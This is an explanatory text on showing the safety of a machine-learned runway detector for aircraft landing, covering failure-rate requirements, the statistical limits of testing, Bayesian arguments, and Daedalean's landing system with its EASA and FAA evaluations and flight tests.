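At 95% confidence, the runway detector fails on at most 0.96% of images. A safety assessment instead requires a function's failure rate per flight hour. To derive that rate from the per-image figure, the company has to work out how failures on individual images affect an approach and how the rest of the aircraft responds.

### How rare a failure has to be

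European and US guidance for large aeroplanes sets a maximum average rate for each class of failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
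| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The last column comes from the same reasoning as a test without misses. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to δ gives:

T = ln(1/δ) / λ

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to collect 3 billion hours, with no changes to the software during that time. The limits for small aircraft are looser. For the simplest class, with a single piston engine, the FAA's guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this limit would still take 3 million failure-free hours.

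Engineers normally calculate such rates only for hardware. For software, they rely on the assurance level to keep errors rare enough. But the safety assessment for a learned detector has to include an error rate.

### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Testing many copies at once takes less calendar time but the same total number of test hours. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, still require far too much testing.

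Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But to confirm independence by experiment, testers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the pair directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an assessor starts with no preference for any failure rate, then after T hours without a failure

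P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

After a million failure-free hours, there is therefore only an even chance of another million without failure. An assessor could be far more confident than this after a feasible test only if they were already very confident before it.

### What prior evidence can add

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, asks the assessor for only part of a prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor is θ sure, from reviews and other development evidence, that the failure rate is at most λ₀. The requirement is a higher rate, λ₁. In the worst case, the rate is exactly λ₀ if the assessor is right and just above λ₁ if not, because a system that barely breaks the requirement is the hardest bad system to expose. After T hours without a failure, the confidence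 that the system meets the requirement is at least

θ · e^(−λ₀T) / (θ · e^(−λ₀T) + (1 − θ) · e^(−λ₁T))

If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 billion per hour, about 830 million failure-free hours make them 95% sure that it is at most 1 in a billion. That is much less than the 3 billion hours needed without the prior confidence, but still too many to test in practice. For a major failure, being 90% sure beforehand that the rate is ten times better than required cuts the test from 300,000 hours to 83,000, which a fleet could fly.

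A stronger prior helps more. If the assessor is 90% sure that the software has no faults, about 39 million failure-free hours bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, even in the worst case. With Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the same result would take a billion hours. But nobody can hold this belief about a detector that is known to miss some runways, so an applicant could hold it only about the conventional software around the detector, or about the whole system's ability to keep a miss from becoming a failure.

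The method also doesn't specify how the assessor should arrive at the 90%. Decades of service experience support the assurance levels for conventional software, but there is very little such experience with learned components, so a high prior confidence in one is hard to defend.

### Misses that come in runs

Suppose the detector misses 1% of images, and the landing function fails if the detector misses five in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five images in a given sequence is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If one miss always means the other four are missed too, the chance is 1 in 100.

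Most real cases lie between these two. Let r be the chance that a miss is followed by another miss. The chance of missing five given consecutive images is then 0.01 · r⁴. Such a run can start at many points in an approach, so the table also gives the chance of at least one run during a 90-second approach filmed at six images a second.

| r | Five particular images | At least one run in the approach |
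|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 19 million |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | about 15% |
| 90% | 1 in 150 | about 30% |
| 100% (the whole approach is missed or none of it) | 1 in 100 | 1% |

The risk per approach is highest when misses come in short bursts. If misses last for whole approaches, they affect only 1% of approaches, but bursts of a second or two can affect many more.

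A test on single images gives the same 1% miss rate in every row, so it can't be used to determine which row applies. The company can instead treat each whole approach as one trial and count the approaches with five consecutive misses. If each flight has one approach, dividing the failure probability per approach by the average flight length in hours gives the failure rate per flight hour. For two-hour flights, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour allows 1 failure in 50,000 approaches.

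Showing this takes about 150,000 independent approaches without a failure. A hundred aircraft making ten approaches a day could record them in 150 days, with the detector running but its output unused. The same fleet would need about 41 years to record enough approaches if the failure were classed as hazardous, and about 4,100 years if it were classed as catastrophic.

### Daedalean's visual landing system

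EASA and Daedalean used a real system much like the runway detector as the running example in their first joint report, published in 2020. According to Cima and colleagues, that report discussed how generalisation guarantees, monitoring and filtering would fit into a safety assessment. Daedalean then studied the system in more detail with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) presents the results. The FAA made it public in May 2022 (AVweb, 2022).

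The system guides small aircraft towards hard-surface runways, from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3, in daylight, with at least 4 km of visibility and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. A second examines a small crop around it and estimates six numbers, such as the angle between the runway's sides. Balduzzi and colleagues chose these six numbers over the eight coordinates of the runway's corners because trees can hide a corner, and because a small error in one corner can cause a large error in altitude. Conventional software then uses the runway's width, from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.

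The requirements mostly concern periods of time and whole flights rather than individual images. For example, they limit the number of false runway detections per flight hour and the probability of failing to detect a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. They also limit the probability that the system marks its guidance as valid when the error is too large.

Balduzzi and colleagues classified the possible failures for a system that advises a pilot and, as an illustration, for a fully autonomous aircraft.

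| Failure | With a pilot | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |

The guidance and monitoring functions therefore need level C with a pilot and level A without one. Runway detection gets level D in both cases, which looks too low for the autonomous aircraft. The analysis for that aircraft covers only failure to detect the runway, not false detection of something that isn't a runway. A false detection could lead to wrong guidance, and the study's fault tree for the piloted aircraft (a diagram of how faults combine to cause a failure) includes it.

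### Filters, monitors, other sensors and the pilot

A filter lets the landing system keep following a runway through a few missed images by extrapolating its position. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the chance of losing the runway at some point in five minutes when the network misses 10% of images. It is 1.6% if the system stops extrapolating after five misses in a row, and about 1 in 6 million if it stops after ten.

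These figures assume independent misses, and Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete assessment would have to include correlations. They measured correlations only for the second network, whose errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. If the first network's misses last as long, runs of ten misses will be common. Waiting longer before giving up also means guiding the aircraft by an extrapolated position for longer.

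A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction of the aircraft's movement, smooths the final position. In simulations of two landing approaches, it removed the large outliers. But the simulations drew a new independent error for every image, which makes any filter look better than it is. Averaging over images also can't remove an error that is the same in every image. If the database gives a runway's width as 33 metres instead of 30, every estimated distance will be 10% too long.

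A monitor that withholds bad guidance can change the failure from wrong guidance without a warning, which the table classifies as catastrophic, to a loss of guidance with a warning, which it classifies as minor.

The landing system's monitor and its Kalman filter both use the second network's estimate of its own uncertainty. If that estimate is right, about 68% of errors should be smaller than one predicted standard deviation. At one stage of training, the share was only 22% to 27% for three of the six outputs on runways excluded from the training data, so the network was overconfident on new runways, where the monitor matters most.

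**Other sensors.** Suppose the camera system gives wrong guidance on 1 in 1,000 approaches and satellite navigation on 1 in 100,000, and the aircraft continues only if they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on at most 1 approach in 100 million. The company can then test each system separately, with about 3,000 and 300,000 approaches, instead of testing the combination with 300 million. But if the camera system is wrong on 1% of the approaches where satellite navigation is also wrong, both are wrong ten times as often, and separate tests wouldn't show it, which is Butler and Finelli's objection again.

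One aim of the FAA project was to provide a backup for when GPS fails or someone sends false signals. Cameras are a good choice because they work so differently from GPS. But the prototype used GPS to help select the runway, and the design uses a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation, to check that the aircraft is within the operating limits. Any claim that the system is independent of GPS would have to account for both links.

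The analysis accounts for the pilot in the severity of the failure, not as a probability. It classifies wrong guidance as only major when a pilot is on board because it assumes that the pilot will see the mistake through the window and correct it. That assumption is reasonable if the guidance disappears or jumps about, but a small, steady error in altitude is much harder to notice.

### A bound with a million images

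Balduzzi and colleagues also show how a generalisation bound could feed into the safety assessment. For each of the six outputs, they divide the error by the standard deviation that the network predicted. They treat the result as normally distributed and bound its average, with a margin of

ε = z · σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of these scaled errors and z depends on the confidence. With a million test images, a cautious σ of 5 and a total risk of 1 in 10 million across all the bounds, z is about 5.8 and the margin is 0.029. A similar calculation then bounds σ itself. The simulations of the Kalman filter use the resulting error distributions.

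The calculation is only an illustration. The project never collected a separate test set, so Balduzzi and colleagues used averages from the validation data and assumed that a million test images would give the same averages. They also left out one runway because its errors were biased.

Collecting a million images would take an estimated 46 hours of filming with a runway in view. If errors stay correlated for three seconds, those images are equivalent to only about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin grows to 0.12.

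The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters more. A normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million images. Without that assumption, the standard deviation guarantees only that at most 4% of errors are that large (Chebyshev's inequality). Balduzzi and colleagues found that their errors were roughly normal but departed from the normal curve mostly at the extremes. Those are the errors that could endanger an aircraft, so counting large errors on new approaches would give better evidence than the fitted curve.

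### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its wing made two flights in Florida with FAA observers on board. It flew 18 approaches, not counting the final landing of each flight. Seven were to two runways at Vero Beach that were not in the networks' training data.

The system gave useful guidance on five of those seven. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock onto the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. On two approaches to a familiar runway, it lost track of the runway for a few seconds during deliberately sharp turns, because the prototype's computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds. While cruising between airports, it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.

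The second flight began in severe glare and continued past sunset. A slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and altitude on one approach, although the approach angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. As the light faded, the system detected the runway later and later, and on the final landing it didn't detect the runway at all. The FAA's pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it, but by then the flight was well outside the system's operating limits.

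Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures well. As a demonstration, the flights support this conclusion, but they provide almost no statistical evidence. Even 18 independent approaches without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 15%. The monitor for unfamiliar images was also switched off because it wasn't finished.

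The networks' results on recorded images show more clearly how much work remained. At the same stage of training as before, the second network's median error in locating the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on real training images and 17.3 pixels on excluded runways, where the worst 5% of errors were above 312 pixels.

In its undated roadmap, *Robust & Safe*, Daedalean planned to get level C certification for the landing system as a pilot's assistant in 2023, then upgrade it to level B in 2024 so that it could land the aircraft automatically in an emergency. EASA's March 2024 concept paper still presented the system as a use case for trying out the agency's guidance, not as an approved product. Destinus, a European defence company, bought Daedalean in 2025.

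### EASA's limits on assurance levels

The planned upgrade to level B also conflicts with that concept paper. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only in components without level A or B items, because there is little operational experience with the guidance and some methods for meeting the hardest objectives don't exist yet. Unsupervised learning is limited to level D, partly because its generalisation bounds aren't mature. The landing system could therefore advise a pilot at level C, but it couldn't land an autonomous aircraft at level A.

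EASA doesn't mention test hours as a reason for the limit, but it falls roughly where testing stops being feasible. A fleet could collect the evidence for a major failure in months but would need decades for a hazardous one.

For now, EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a machine learning component. This would probably exclude the argument that the runway sign classifier meets level C by combining two different networks at level D. The strict rule makes sense as long as nobody can show that two networks fail independently.

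NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal, so it has not lifted these limits for any applicant, and ED-324 will also go no higher than level C at first. The FAA approved a method of compliance for a Collins Aerospace function, but that function is only level D.
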